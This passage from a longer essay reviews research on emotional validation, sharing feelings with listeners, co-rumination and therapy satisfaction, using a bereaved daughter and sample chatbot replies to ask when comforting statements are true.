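- *Her guilt is common.* This is true if many people in her position feel the same.
- *Her guilt is deserved.* This is true if she did something wrong, and wrong enough to match the strength of the feeling.

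A feeling can be understandable, common or fitting without being all three. The woman who fears her boss's haircut has an understandable fear, but few people share it and it may not be fitting. Many people who survive an accident feel guilty towards those who died, although they did nothing wrong, so their guilt is common but not fitting. If everyone in an office takes bribes and only one official feels guilty about it, that official's guilt is fitting but uncommon.

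The handout blurs this distinction. It rightly warns against "validating the invalid", but explains this as validating behaviour that isn't normal. By that test, the other officials' easy consciences would be valid but the guilty man's troubled one would not.

Whether the daughter's guilt is fitting depends less than she thinks on whether earlier treatment would have saved her father. If he complained of crushing chest pain and she put him off because she had theatre tickets, some guilt would be fitting even if no hospital could have saved him. But if he mentioned indigestion and they sensibly agreed to wait until Monday, guilt would not be fitting, even if an earlier visit would have saved his life. If she was a little impatient with him, a little guilt is fitting, but not as much as if she had killed him.

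This reveals a weakness in reply B, which so far has looked like the honest one. It is safe to say that guilt is common after a death, but reply B also says that she acted on what she knew. That is a claim about whether her guilt is deserved, and it could be false. A brother who was in the room that day might be able to make it, but a chatbot has only her account, so it would do better to tell her that nothing she has described suggests she knew it was urgent. Validating statements can therefore be true or false, depending on what they claim.

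An emotion close to guilt may also be fitting. In his essay *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly try to console him by telling him he wasn't at fault, but they would think less of him if he accepted the consolation too readily. Williams calls the driver's feeling *agent-regret*, meaning regret at having been the one who did it. The daughter may feel something similar about having been the one who said "let's wait". If so, "it wasn't your fault" is true but doesn't address most of what she feels. A friend who says "it must be awful that it was you who told him to wait" would come closer to what she feels without blaming her.

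### Does validation help, or does invalidation hurt?

Experiments on validation rarely separate validating a feeling from agreeing with the person. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* describes experiments in which students told a researcher about a time they were intensely angry, for example over a theft or an unfaithful partner. The researchers' validating phrases included "I understand you feel angry", which only reflects the feeling, and "Of course you'd be angry about that", which comes close to taking the student's side, though the researcher had heard only that side. If a student felt better afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether being understood or being agreed with had helped.

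It is also hard to decide what to compare validation with. Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) gave undergraduates a stressful maths task and either validating or invalidating feedback. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that the invalidated students felt increasingly negative, and that their heart rates and skin conductance, a measure of sweating that increases with arousal, both rose. The validated students' heart rates fell and their skin conductance rose less steeply, but their reported feelings did not change significantly, so this is weak evidence that validation comforted them. There was also no neutral group, so validation may look helpful only because invalidation did harm.

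Greville-Harris and colleagues set out to fix this by adding a control group. They recruited 90 healthy volunteers with an average age of about 22 and excluded anyone with a history of psychological disorder. The volunteers did three rounds of mental arithmetic that nobody could finish in the time allowed. After each round, two of the three groups told the experimenter how they felt and heard about two minutes of prepared replies. The validated group heard remarks such as "lots of people have said that they felt that way", while the invalidated group heard remarks such as "nobody else has said that they felt that way". (Both can't have been true of the same frustration, which shows again that normalising a feeling is a factual claim.)

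The control group typed their feelings into an online form and got no reply, though Kuo and colleagues describe this as a neutral response.

| Result | Validated | No reply | Invalidated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that the experimenter understood and accepted their responses (out of 5) | 4.75 | 4.18 | 2.26 |
| Felt safe during the task (out of 4) | 3.83 | 3.77 | 3.27 |
| Number unwilling to take part again | 1 | 1 | 8 |

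The invalidated volunteers' heart rates also rose over the session compared with those of both other groups. The invalidated group reported more negative feelings than the validated group, but not significantly more than the control group, which got no reply. Positive feelings did not differ significantly between the groups. The control group had lower skin conductance than either of the others, which the researchers attributed to these volunteers having no conversation to make them nervous.

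Greville-Harris and colleagues conclude that avoiding invalidation may matter more than offering validation. That seems a fair reading for healthy young people annoyed by arithmetic, but extending it to grief without more evidence would be a mistake, partly because the control group scored 4.18 for feeling understood. These volunteers had typed into a form and received no reply, yet they still rated the experimenter as understanding. People may give a polite stranger the benefit of the doubt, especially when they have little at stake. The control group's high score left validation hardly any room to improve on it, and a woman who fears that her family blames her might not give a stranger the same benefit of the doubt.

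The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of validation, because the validated group had a conversation and the control group didn't. If talking to a stranger about failing at sums is mildly stressful, validation may have offset that stress, and the experiment would show no benefit. A better control group would talk to an attentive experimenter who made neutral remarks.

Some evidence suggests that validation does more than avoid harm. Kuo and colleagues describe a study that interviewed people about their back pain. Those who received validating responses reported less pain, less frustration and fewer negative feelings afterwards, and were more satisfied with the interview, while those who received invalidating responses grew more frustrated and angry. But the study, like Shenk and Fruzzetti's, compared validation only with invalidation, so the benefit may have come simply from talking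 about the pain to somebody who wasn't dismissive.

### Which feelings respond to validation?

Kuo and colleagues asked whether the effect depends on the emotion. They had 126 undergraduates in Toronto listen to two short recordings and imagine themselves in each story. In one, the listener's mother is disappointed by poor exam marks, and in the other, the listener makes serious social mistakes in a job interview. After each recording, students rated twelve emotions, and a computer identified the strongest. It then told them either that 90% of others had reported similarly or that only 10% had. Every student received both messages, in random order.

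Students used a dial to rate their feelings throughout, from 0 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). After the 90% message, the average rose only from 4.07 to 4.21, which was not statistically significant in the simple before-and-after comparison. After the 10% message, which should have made them feel worse, the average rose from 4.34 to 5.46. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the message may have been a slight relief after the unpleasant story, or may have surprised or interested the students. No students saw a blank screen instead of a message, so it is impossible to know how much their mood would have recovered without one.

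The results for particular emotions depended on how much trouble students generally had managing their feelings, which the researchers measured by questionnaire. When the strongest emotion was sadness, or was in the group that combined shame, guilt and rejection, students with more trouble improved more after the 90% message. When it was fear, those with more trouble improved less. There was no clear relationship for anger, but only eight students were in that group. Heart rate fell after the 90% message in the shame and anger groups and did not change significantly in the others.

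Kuo and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the contrast between shame and fear. A person who is ashamed thinks something is wrong with her in particular, so learning that most people would feel the same is reassuring. But learning that most people are afraid may seem to confirm a frightened person's belief that there is something to fear. In D'Arms and Jacobson's terms, a claim that a feeling is common can also be evidence about whether it is fitting, and that evidence can be welcome or unwelcome. If the daughter hears that nine in ten bereaved children feel guilty, she may conclude that guilt is simply part of grief, or that most of them, like her, could have done more.

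The experiment tested only a minimal form of validation, which limits what we can conclude from it. The message lasted ten seconds, came from a computer and contained nothing about the student except the name of an emotion. It corresponds at most to the fifth of Linehan's levels, treating a response as normal. The 10% message was an equally minimal form of invalidation, because unusual doesn't mean wrong, and some students may have liked it. Guilt was the strongest emotion for only eight students in each condition, so the experiment provides little evidence about guilt in particular. The researchers also ran many comparisons without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

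### A year of validation without pressure to change

None of these experiments lasted longer than a laboratory session. In 2002, Linehan and her colleagues published a much longer trial with 23 heroin-dependent women who also had borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves intense, unstable emotions and impulsive behaviour. They randomly assigned eleven women to a year of DBT and twelve to "comprehensive validation therapy" together with a 12-step programme such as Narcotics Anonymous. The validation therapy used DBT's main acceptance techniques. The Psychiatric Times article *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Patients Dually Diagnosed With Borderline Personality Disorder* describes it as pure acceptance, without direct emphasis on changing behaviour.

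All the women also took levomethadyl, a medicine that replaces heroin. The researchers tested the women's urine three times a week and asked them about their drug use, so they could compare the women's reports with the test results.

All twelve women in validation therapy stayed for the whole year, compared with seven of the eleven (64%) in DBT. Opiate use fell from its starting level in both groups, but during the last four months it rose significantly in the validation group, while the DBT group kept its gains. The women in validation therapy also reported their opiate use less accurately.

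At 16 months, four months after treatment ended, the groups differed little. About 27% of urine tests in the DBT group were positive for opiates, compared with 33% in the validation group. Both groups also had less severe psychiatric symptoms than when they began. Quoting only the late rise in opiate use makes validation therapy sound worse than it turned out to be.

With twelve women in a group, one or two relapses can change the result considerably. The four women who left DBT may have been the most likely to use heroin, and losing them would make DBT look better than it was. Because every woman received both medication and therapy, we can't tell from the trial how much of the overall improvement came from validation. Linehan, who developed DBT, also had an interest in the outcome. Psychiatric Times calls the findings preliminary and says a larger study was under way.

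The two treatments also differed in ways other than whether therapists pressed for change. DBT included weekly classes in skills such as tolerating distress, and patients could phone their therapist between sessions. Women in the validation group were attending a 12-step programme, which has its own demands about abstinence. So the late rise might be due to the lack of pressure from the therapist, the lack of skills training, or chance.

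The attendance figures are harder to dismiss, even in so small a trial. A clinic that judged its therapists by how many patients kept coming would have preferred validation therapy, even during the months when opiate use was rising. But keeping patients does matter, since a therapist can't help someone who has left. DBT therapists use validation partly to keep patients in treatment. According to Psychiatric Times, the first few sessions of DBT for drug users contain a lot of validation and put less emphasis on immediate change, so that the patient becomes attached to the treatment. In an earlier trial of 28 women, those who received DBT dropped out less often than those who received usual care.

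The inaccurate reports could have more than one cause. DBT patients record their drug use and what led to it on a diary card every day, so the DBT group may have reported more accurately because they had a year's practice at keeping track. Women in the validation group may also have found it hard to admit a relapse to a therapist who had been warm and accepting for months, though this doesn't explain the difference between the groups very well, because DBT therapists are also supposed to respond to relapses without judgement. Either way, researchers who relied only on the women's own reports would have had a less reliable picture of the validation group than of the DBT group.

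## Does the relief of being listened to last?

People who tell a friend about something upsetting usually hope that talking will make it trouble them less. Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain, has spent decades testing whether it does. He calls the habit the *social sharing of emotion*, which means telling other people, in the hours, days or weeks after an emotional event, what happened and how it felt. Rimé, Paez and colleagues report in *The Social Sharing of Emotions in Interpersonal and in Collective Situations* that people do this after 80 to 95% of emotional events. They talk somewhat less about events that involved shame or guilt, so the bereaved daughter may have told many people that her father died but hardly anyone that she had put off his hospital visit.

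*Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) describes a survey in which 89% of 1,024 laypeople agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief, and almost nobody disagreed. "Relief" could mean feeling better that evening, or it could mean *recovery*, a lasting fall in the distress the event causes. To measure recovery, researchers ask people how upset they feel when they think about the event, then ask again days or months later.

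In a long series of questionnaire studies, Zech and colleagues compared how much people had talked about an event with how far they had recovered from it, and generally found no correlation. By the time of the study, events that people had kept secret were no more upsetting than events they had talked about. These comparisons can't show whether talking helps recovery, because people who recover slowly go on wanting to talk. If talking helped a little but the worst-affected people talked the most, the two effects could cancel out.

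### Feeling helped without recovering

Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who talks about what. Zech and Rimé (2005), in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?*, report two such experiments. In the first, people talked about their feelings during an upsetting event, about the facts of it, or about something trivial. In the second, they talked about an event that still upset them, about a different emotional event, about trivial topics, or not at all. Distress about the event fell in every group. Those who had talked about their feelings recovered no better than the others at the follow-ups after three days, a week or two months. But people who had talked about negative emotional experiences reported more benefit than the control groups.

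Zech's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of the Communication of Emotional Experiences* (2000), gives detailed results for an experiment with the same design as the first. She asked 51 psychology students to recall the most upsetting event of their lives, which for a quarter of them was a death. An experimenter then interviewed each student for about 20 minutes. One group described their feelings during the event, another described only the facts, and a third described an ordinary day at university.

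| Average rating | Feelings | Facts | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset about the event before the interview (1–10) | 6.00 | 6.75 | 6.06 |
| Upset about the event a week later (1–10) | 4.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Benefit of the interview, rated after two months (0–6) | 3.94 | 3.57 | 2.60 |

The groups differed significantly in their ratings of benefit but not in recovery. Still, the students who had talked about the event improved by about two points in a week, while those who had described an ordinary day improved by only one. Each group had just 17 students, so Zech could easily have missed a modest effect of talking.

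Students who believed more firmly that talking helps also reported more benefit from the interview. They may have been reporting what they expected to happen, but Zech asked about this belief only in the final questionnaire, so a helpful interview could equally have strengthened the belief. Students who reported more benefit also had a larger fall in negative emotions about the event, but reported benefit was not significantly linked to any of the eight other measures of recovery.

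The thesis also describes a larger experiment, with 256 people and the same four groups as the article's second experiment. Zech and colleagues report that people who talked about a different upsetting event also found the interview more useful and comforting than the control groups did, so the benefit can't have depended on working through the event the researchers were tracking. But half an hour of somebody's attention was not enough by itself, because people who talked about trivial topics for about as long reported less benefit.

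This experiment could have missed a real effect, because many people in the comparison groups talked about the event anyway and Zech left them out of the analysis. Altogether she excluded 48% of those who were not supposed to talk at all, compared with 13% of those who were supposed to talk about the event. The people who talked anyway were probably the ones the event troubled most. Without them, the silent group may have seemed to recover easily on its own.

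People can also feel helped without recovering after disasters. In psychological debriefing, survivors or rescue workers meet in a group soon after the event, and each describes what happened and the worst part of it. Zech and colleagues cite a review of six randomised trials. Two found that debriefing reduced later symptoms, two found no difference and two found some harm. Yet in other studies, a large majority of participants called their debriefing useful. Debriefing is not much like ringing a friend, since it happens in a group and at a time somebody else chose, but these findings do show that people can sincerely call something useful when it hasn't reduced their symptoms.

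### An upsetting film and four kinds of listener

How the listener responds may matter more than whether people talk. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested this with 89 young people, each of whom came to the laboratory with a friend, partner or sibling who studied psychology. The participant watched a nine-and-a-half-minute video alone. It showed two teenage girls describing how they had been forced into prostitution as children, traders mistreating animals at livestock markets and, in the last part, Nazi concentration camps.

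Meanwhile, the listener, a psychology student, read instructions for the five-to-ten-minute conversation to follow. Half the listeners had to be empathic and sympathetic, and the other half had to stay emotionally neutral. Half of each group also had to *reframe* the video by offering a more positive way to look at it. For example, they pointed out that the pictures had helped to close the livestock markets and toughen laws against child sex tourism, and that human beings also develop vaccines and help the homeless. The listeners who did not reframe it gave no opinions.

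Participants answered questions straight after the conversation. Two days later, 81 of them came back, watched the video again and answered more questions.

| Average rating by participants | Empathy and reframing | Empathy only | Reframing only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset by the video, first day (1–10) | 6.50 | 7.55 | 5.82 | 6.65 |
| Upset by the video, two days later (1–10) | 6.09 | 7.15 | 5.30 | 7.02 |
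| Close to the listener, first day (1–7) | 6.43 | 6.50 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
| Lonely, first day (20–100) | 29.78 | 31.45 | 35.05 | 35.13 |
| Lonely, two days later (20–100) | 31.10 | 32.05 | 35.05 | 34.85 |
| Benefit of the conversation, rated two days later (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.23 | 3.70 |

Participants whose listeners reframed the video were less upset by it on both days, while empathic listening at first made participants more upset. Nils and Rimé had predicted both results, the second because empathic listening encourages people to relive what they saw. Empathy therefore didn't relieve distress about the video even on the first day, but it did make participants feel closer to the listener and less lonely.

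Two days later, neither the effect on closeness nor the effect on loneliness was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that both had faded, again as predicted. That seems right for closeness, but the gap in loneliness between the empathic and neutral conditions only shrank from about 4.5 points to about 3.4, so it may have lasted. It may also have existed before the conversation, when nobody measured loneliness.

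Nils and Rimé slightly overstate their findings when they say that the results supported all their hypotheses. They expected reframing to restore people's faith in the world. It did improve participants' opinion of human nature, but its effect on their belief that the world is just fell short of statistical significance. The effect of empathy on perceived benefit also fell short, and that result matters most for deciding how much weight to give ratings.

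If that result is real, choosing by ratings between a listener who only empathized and one who only reframed would slightly favor the empathic one, whose friends stayed more upset. But listeners who did both got the highest rating, and their friends were less upset than those who got empathy alone. Choosing by ratings alone would have worked quite well here, as long as a listener who did both was available.

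The benefit score also combines different claims. One item was "the conversation made me feel better", which a participant who felt less lonely could truthfully endorse. Another was that the conversation had given her a different perspective, which she could be wrong about. Nils and Rimé suggest that people mistake the comfort of being listened to for a reduction in the distress itself. Elsewhere, Rimé and colleagues treat the ratings as accurate, because upsetting events leave people anxious, insecure and helpless, and company relieves those feelings. The two explanations are compatible, because someone can correctly report feeling better but be mistaken about why.

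Listeners assigned to reframe were instructed to insist that the participant's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate", which is validation at the fifth of Linehan's levels. Even the supposedly neutral reframers therefore did some validating, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare validation with reframing. Participants may have been helped by hearing both that their feelings made sense and that there was another way to see the events.

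Nils and Rimé describe an earlier experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues that had a similar result. People who talked to a supportive, validating listener after an upsetting film recovered no better than people who didn't talk. Only those whose listener challenged their view of the film recovered better.

### Why sympathy may leave the distress where it was

According to Rimé, an event keeps upsetting people as long as they interpret it the same way. It may have ended a hope or contradicted their beliefs about the world, and each time they remember it, that interpretation produces the emotion again. Describing the event to a sympathetic listener also brings back the emotion, without changing what they think the event means. But distress also makes people want company and reassurance, much as a frightened child wants a parent, and a sympathetic listener can provide both.

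The daughter believes that her father died because she said "let's wait". If a friend puts an arm round her, she is less alone with that belief, but she still holds it the next morning. She may start to see her decision differently if he asks whether she would blame her brother for making the same one with the same information.

The risk of reframing is that a comforting interpretation can be false. Reply A, which assured her that nothing she did could have mattered, is also a reframing, and believing it might lower her distress for years. In the film experiment, Nils and Rimé counted a stronger belief in a just world as a good result, although a video about genocide gives little reason to believe the world is just. Lasting recovery is better evidence that a conversation helped than an evening's relief is, but it is no better evidence that what the listener said was true.

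### Comfort first, and a new perspective later?

Reframing can also come too soon. Rimé and colleagues argue that people who have just had a shock do not feel ready to change their hopes or their first view of what happened. People do most of their talking about the event in this early period. Nils and Rimé therefore suggest offering sympathy at first and a new perspective later.

The advice is sensible, but they did not test it. In their experiment, reframing began within minutes of the film and worked. The participants had lost nothing, though, and could accept a brighter view of livestock markets without giving up hope of anything. A daughter who hears about the bright side on the day of the funeral may conclude that her friend wants her to stop crying.

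Some evidence on timing comes from experiments in which people write about past traumas, alone and without sympathy. Zech and colleagues report that these people later visited a health centre for illness less often than people who wrote about trivial things. Rimé and colleagues think that writing is more likely than early conversation to make people reconsider an event, partly because they often write about the distant past. That is plausible, but better health isn't the same as recovery from the event, and solitary writing differs from conversation in many ways besides timing.

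Very upset people may also want more than sympathy. Simply Psychology's *Dynamics of interpersonal emotion regulation* summarises a 2025 study in which stronger emotion increased people's desire for both emotional support and help in thinking about the problem. People in that study tended to receive the kind of support they sought, but listeners don't always recognise what that is. In *I hear you (not)* (2018), people described a worry to a camera as if talking to a friend. Those seeking comfort spoke more about their emotions, while those seeking a different perspective said more about how they saw the situation. In two further experiments, listeners assumed that both kinds of speaker mainly wanted comfort. A friend who isn't sure could ask the daughter which she wants.

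### When friends keep going over the same problem

A single sympathetic conversation is unlikely to do much harm, but some friends discuss the same problems repeatedly. They speculate about causes, dwell on how bad they feel and encourage each other to keep talking. Psychologists call this *co-rumination*, and *Problem Talk in Adolescence* places it between confiding in a friend and brooding.

Psychologist Amanda Rose suspected that co-rumination strengthens friendships but makes the friends unhappier. Rose, Carlson and Waller tested this over time in young people from middle childhood to mid-adolescence in *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination with Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007). According to Youth Today's summary (2007), girls who co-ruminated more later had better friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety, and these changes in turn led to more co-rumination.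 Among boys, co-rumination predicted better friendships but not more symptoms.

It isn't clear why the sexes differed. Co-rumination is especially common among adolescent girls, so perhaps few boys do enough of it to suffer. The difference may also not be very stable. *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect* notes that later studies have had mixed results on whether sex affects the link between co-rumination and friendship quality.

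Other studies have not always found this harm. In *Clarifying co-rumination*, a study of 83 girls in early adolescence, those who co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms at the time, but the study did not find that their symptoms got worse later as a result. With so few girls, a small effect would have been hard to detect. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017) followed 526 adolescents in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*. Social anxiety tended to lead to depressive symptoms, but among the more anxious adolescents this link was weaker if they co-ruminated with friends online. For socially anxious teenagers, having someone to go over problems with may do more good than harm.

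None of these studies assigned anyone to co-ruminate, and a bad year at home could give a girl both more to discuss and more reason to be depressed. Even so, Rose's results are a warning about ratings. A girl whose friend listens to the same worry every night would have good reason to call her a wonderful friend, and might be right, even as her anxiety grew. (Repeated reassurance from a therapist can raise a similar problem.)

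### Closeness without recovery

One could object that this research measures the wrong thing, because people don't confide in friends only to feel less distressed, and closeness is a benefit in itself. Rimé and colleagues argue that sharing emotions strengthens the bond between speaker and listener and keeps a whole community informed about its members' lives. They describe a study of 33 students who visited a hospital morgue. The students told friends, who told other friends, and within ten days nearly 900 people had heard about the visit. News of a death spreads in the same way, and some of the people who hear it will write or bring food.

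Suppose the daughter calls the same friend every Sunday for a year and feels as guilty at the end as she did at the start. The calls still kept her from being alone with her guilt. If that was what she wanted, they did not fail, even though the measures in these experiments would show no benefit.

The calls would harm her if she took the comfort as a sign that her guilt was lifting, and so never asked the hospital what had happened or spoke to a counsellor. Her friend might hesitate to suggest either for fear of seeming tired of listening. He has some reason not to worry, because participants in the film experiment felt almost exactly as close to listeners who offered a new perspective along with sympathy as to those who offered only sympathy.

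## Do satisfied therapy clients recover more?

Unlike a supportive friend, a therapist has to try to help clients recover, and the clinics and insurers that pay for therapy want to know whether it works. They often ask clients how satisfied they are, which is cheap and takes a couple of minutes. The more closely satisfaction follows improvement in symptoms, the more they can learn about recovery from the answers.

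### What clients answer, and why the answers are so favourable

The Client Satisfaction Questionnaire, or CSQ-8, is one of the most widely used forms. Clients answer eight questions on a scale from 1 to 4, so their totals run from 8 to 32. Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues (2022), in *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8*, collected answers from 338 outpatients in Trondheim at the end of treatment:

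| Question, in short | Average (1–4) | Chose one of the two lower answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service | 2.98 | 28% |
| Got the kind of service they wanted | 2.95 | 26% |
| Service met their needs | 2.74 | 36% |
| Would recommend it to a friend | 3.21 | 13% |
| Satisfied with the amount of help | 2.84 | 35% |
| Helped them deal with their problems | 3.04 | 28% |
| Satisfied overall | 2.96 | 29% |
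| Would come back | 3.13 | 20% |

The total satisfaction score adds constitutive and evidential ratings. A client's rating of her satisfaction with the amount of help she got is constitutive, because she is the authority on it. Her rating of whether the help let her deal with her problems is evidential, because she could be wrong. *Caregiver Satisfaction and Perceptions of Trauma-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* gives the most favourable answer to the second question as "Yes, they helped a great deal". Since that question is about the outcome, satisfaction scores should correlate with outcomes at least a little.

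Clients give similar answers to all eight questions. Pedersen and colleagues found that a single underlying opinion accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers. Even so, over a third of the patients gave one of the lower answers when asked whether the service had met their needs, compared with only 13% when asked whether they would recommend it to a friend. The English pupils who called chatbots helpful but still wanted more help gave similarly mixed answers.

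Satisfaction scores tend to cluster near the top. In Trondheim, the most common total was the maximum of 32, which 10.4% of patients gave. In a Spanish sample that Pedersen and colleagues cite, 20% gave the maximum. *From Goals to Gains* (Iovoli, Rieger and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.76 out of 4 among 645 patients at a university clinic in Osnabrück. These patients had cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question the thoughts and change the habits that keep their problems going.

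One reason is that unhappy clients often leave before anyone gives them the satisfaction form. Lawlor, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Service-user Satisfaction with Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Psychosis*, studied CBT for people with a history of hallucinations or delusions. Of 296 clients who attended at least five sessions, 242 came to a final assessment and 165 completed the form, of whom 96% were satisfied. Clients who didn't complete the form had improved less in depression and anxiety. They also cite an NHS England evaluation in which 78% of people who stopped therapy partway said it had helped them only a little or not at all.

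How researchers ask can also affect satisfaction scores. Hasler, Moergeli and colleagues (2004), in *Patient Satisfaction With Outpatient Psychiatric Treatment*, posted questionnaires to former patients in Zurich and telephoned some of those who hadn't replied. Those who answered by telephone gave higher scores, perhaps because it is awkward to criticise a clinic aloud.

High satisfaction scores may also be deserved. In Osnabrück, patients' average symptom score fell during therapy from 1.00 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Satisfaction also isn't high everywhere. *Mental health service satisfaction among adults with mental illness* cites surveys with satisfaction rates from 93% among outpatients in Geneva to 27% among people with schizophrenia in Kuwait.

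Whatever the cause, the clustering makes satisfaction hard to study, because researchers can't relate satisfaction to anything else when it barely varies. Only six of Lawlor and colleagues' clients rated themselves as less than satisfied, so the researchers had to compare the 105 who were "very satisfied" with everyone else.

### How satisfaction relates to symptoms

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation.

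Pekarik and Wolff (1996), in *Relationship of satisfaction to symptom change, follow-up adjustment, and clinical significance*, followed 152 adult outpatients at three community mental health centres. Clients rated their main problem and completed a symptom checklist at intake, ten weeks later and five months later, and rated their satisfaction the last two times. They tested whether satisfaction was correlated with the clients' improvement, with how they were doing afterwards, and with whether they had changed enough to matter clinically. None of the correlations with the clients' own measures was statistically significant. A sample of this size could easily miss a correlation of 0.1, but probably not one of 0.4.

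Researchers in San Diego interviewed 369 young people who had used publicly funded mental health services, along with their parents, and interviewed them again two years later. They predicted each final symptom score from the starting score, then added satisfaction to see how much the prediction improved. Satisfaction explained at most another 4.2% of the variation in final scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2.

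Lawlor and colleagues found no relationship between satisfaction and changes in psychotic symptoms, depression or anxiety, but satisfied clients reported more improvement in their quality of life. They also thought more highly of their therapists and remembered expecting more progress. However, they were recalling those expectations at the end of therapy, and their satisfaction might well have led them to remember being more hopeful than they were.

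In that study, Lawlor and colleagues found that clients' ratings of their own progress and the skills they had learned did correlate with improvements in depression, anxiety and delusions, though not with changes in hearing voices. Clients apparently knew roughly how much better they were but didn't base their satisfaction on it.

*Single-Item Patient-Rated Helpfulness and Improvement as an Alternative to Standardized Questionnaires* (Sewerynek, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from 135 young adults who had CBT by instant message with a human therapist. About a month after their last session, the patients said whether the sessions had been helpful and how much they had improved. Both answers were related to the change in their symptom scores, but once the researchers accounted for reported improvement, the helpfulness answer added nothing significant. This may be partly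 because patients could only answer yes or no about helpfulness but had five options for improvement. Still, a clinic that wants to know whether patients have improved would do well to ask them directly about improvement.

Some recent and larger studies have found a closer relationship between satisfaction and symptoms:

| Study | Clients | Relationship between satisfaction and outcome |
|---|---|---|
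| Pekarik and Wolff | 152 adult outpatients | Not significant on clients' own measures; low but significant on therapists' ratings |
| San Diego study | 369 young people | At most 4.2% of variation, almost all on young people's own measures |
| Lawlor and colleagues | 165 people with a history of psychosis | None with symptoms; some with quality of life |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 323 outpatients with symptom data | Correlation of 0.36 with improvement |
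| Iovoli and colleagues | 645 CBT patients | Correlation of 0.30 with having fewer symptoms at the end |

Iovoli and colleagues' figure reflects patients' condition at the end of therapy rather than how much they improved. But patients' distress at the start had little relation to their later satisfaction, and adjusting for it using the published correlations gives a figure of about 0.30. This is similar to the correlation of 0.278 that Fluckiger (2018) reports between outcome and the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond and shared aims of client and therapist.

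It isn't clear why the newer figures are higher. In Trondheim the satisfaction scores were more spread out than usual, which makes a relationship easier to detect, but in Osnabrück they were very tightly clustered. The older conclusion that satisfaction is unrelated to recovery now looks too strong, at least for ordinary outpatients. But even the highest of these correlations leaves nearly nine tenths of the variation in improvement unexplained.

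### When one person fills in both forms

In most of these studies, the client who reported being satisfied also reported feeling better. A client in a good mood on the last day of therapy will probably rate both her therapist and her symptoms more favourably, and one who has just argued with her landlord will probably rate both less favourably. The two scores will then rise and fall together even if satisfaction has nothing to do with recovery.

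A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. If mood on the day accounted for a fifth of the variation in satisfaction scores and a fifth of the variation in symptom outcomes, and nothing else connected them, the correlation between the two would be 0.2, about as high as any the San Diego researchers found.

Comparing symptoms before and after therapy removes some but not all of this inflation. A client who always ticks the cheerful end of a scale does so both times, so the habit cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. Her mood on the final day affects only the later score, so it still affects the result.

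Checking whether satisfied clients recover more requires someone other than the client to rate the outcome. The San Diego researchers asked the young people, their parents and trained interviewers. The young people's satisfaction was related to improvement on every measure they completed themselves, but it was unrelated to improvement as the interviewers judged it and almost unrelated to what the parents reported. The one exception was that young people who thought the service had met their needs tended to have parents who saw them functioning better.

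Parents don't see everything, so what looks like inflation here may be accurate reporting. A sixteen-year-old may have stopped lying awake worrying without her father ever learning that she used to. Her own report would then be more accurate than his, and the missing relationship with his report would only reflect what he didn't know.

Pekarik and Wolff's results don't fit well with the idea that shared mood produced the correlations. If it had, satisfaction should have correlated more closely with clients' own symptom scores than with therapists' ratings, but they found the reverse. Perhaps therapists could judge improvement better than clients could, or perhaps they assumed that friendly, grateful clients were doing well.

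Hasler and colleagues' study is usually cited against the claim that satisfaction and outcome are unrelated. They sent a questionnaire to 161 people who had received at least eight sessions of treatment, and 97 returned it. The former patients rated their satisfaction, marked which of 67 things therapy had helped them do, and named the three most important changes. Those who named a change in how they coped with particular problems or symptoms were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.33), as were those who named a change in their relationships (0.28). Those who reported no change were less satisfied (−0.41).

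These patients' ratings evidently reflected more than their therapists' charm. But they gave both sets of answers in one sitting, 9 to 21 months after treatment, and nobody had measured their symptoms before and after. Patients who remember a therapist fondly may find it easier to think of ways the therapist helped. Hasler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which way the influence runs. They also suggest that satisfaction might track perceived change better than measured change because a small improvement on a checklist can make a great difference to a particular patient. For example, a patient who can take the bus again may hardly mind that she still ticks most of the boxes for anxiety.

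The same problem affects clients' judgements of particular skills. *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) covers 18 studies of clients' ratings of how well their therapists worked with people from different cultural backgrounds. These ratings correlated 0.75 with other measures of how therapy was going, such as satisfaction, the alliance and the therapist's general competence, but only 0.29 with improvement in symptoms.

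A correlation of 0.75 is so high that clients may mostly have been giving the same general opinion of the therapist in different ratings. Alternatively, therapists who understand a client's background may form better relationships. Researchers would need outside observers to rate the therapists to distinguish these explanations, and the meta-analysis recommends developing such ratings. Its figures may also be too high, since published studies had an average correlation of 0.67 and unpublished dissertations only 0.28.

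### Picking the most satisfied of ten

Suppose a clinic manager wants to write up a case that went well. She pulls ten client files at random and chooses the most satisfied client. How well is that client likely to have recovered?

If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the highest of ten random scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out scores are.) If the correlation between satisfaction and outcome is 0.2, each extra standard deviation of satisfaction goes with an extra 0.2 standard deviations of outcome. So the expected gain in outcome is:

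> 1.54 × 0.2 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations

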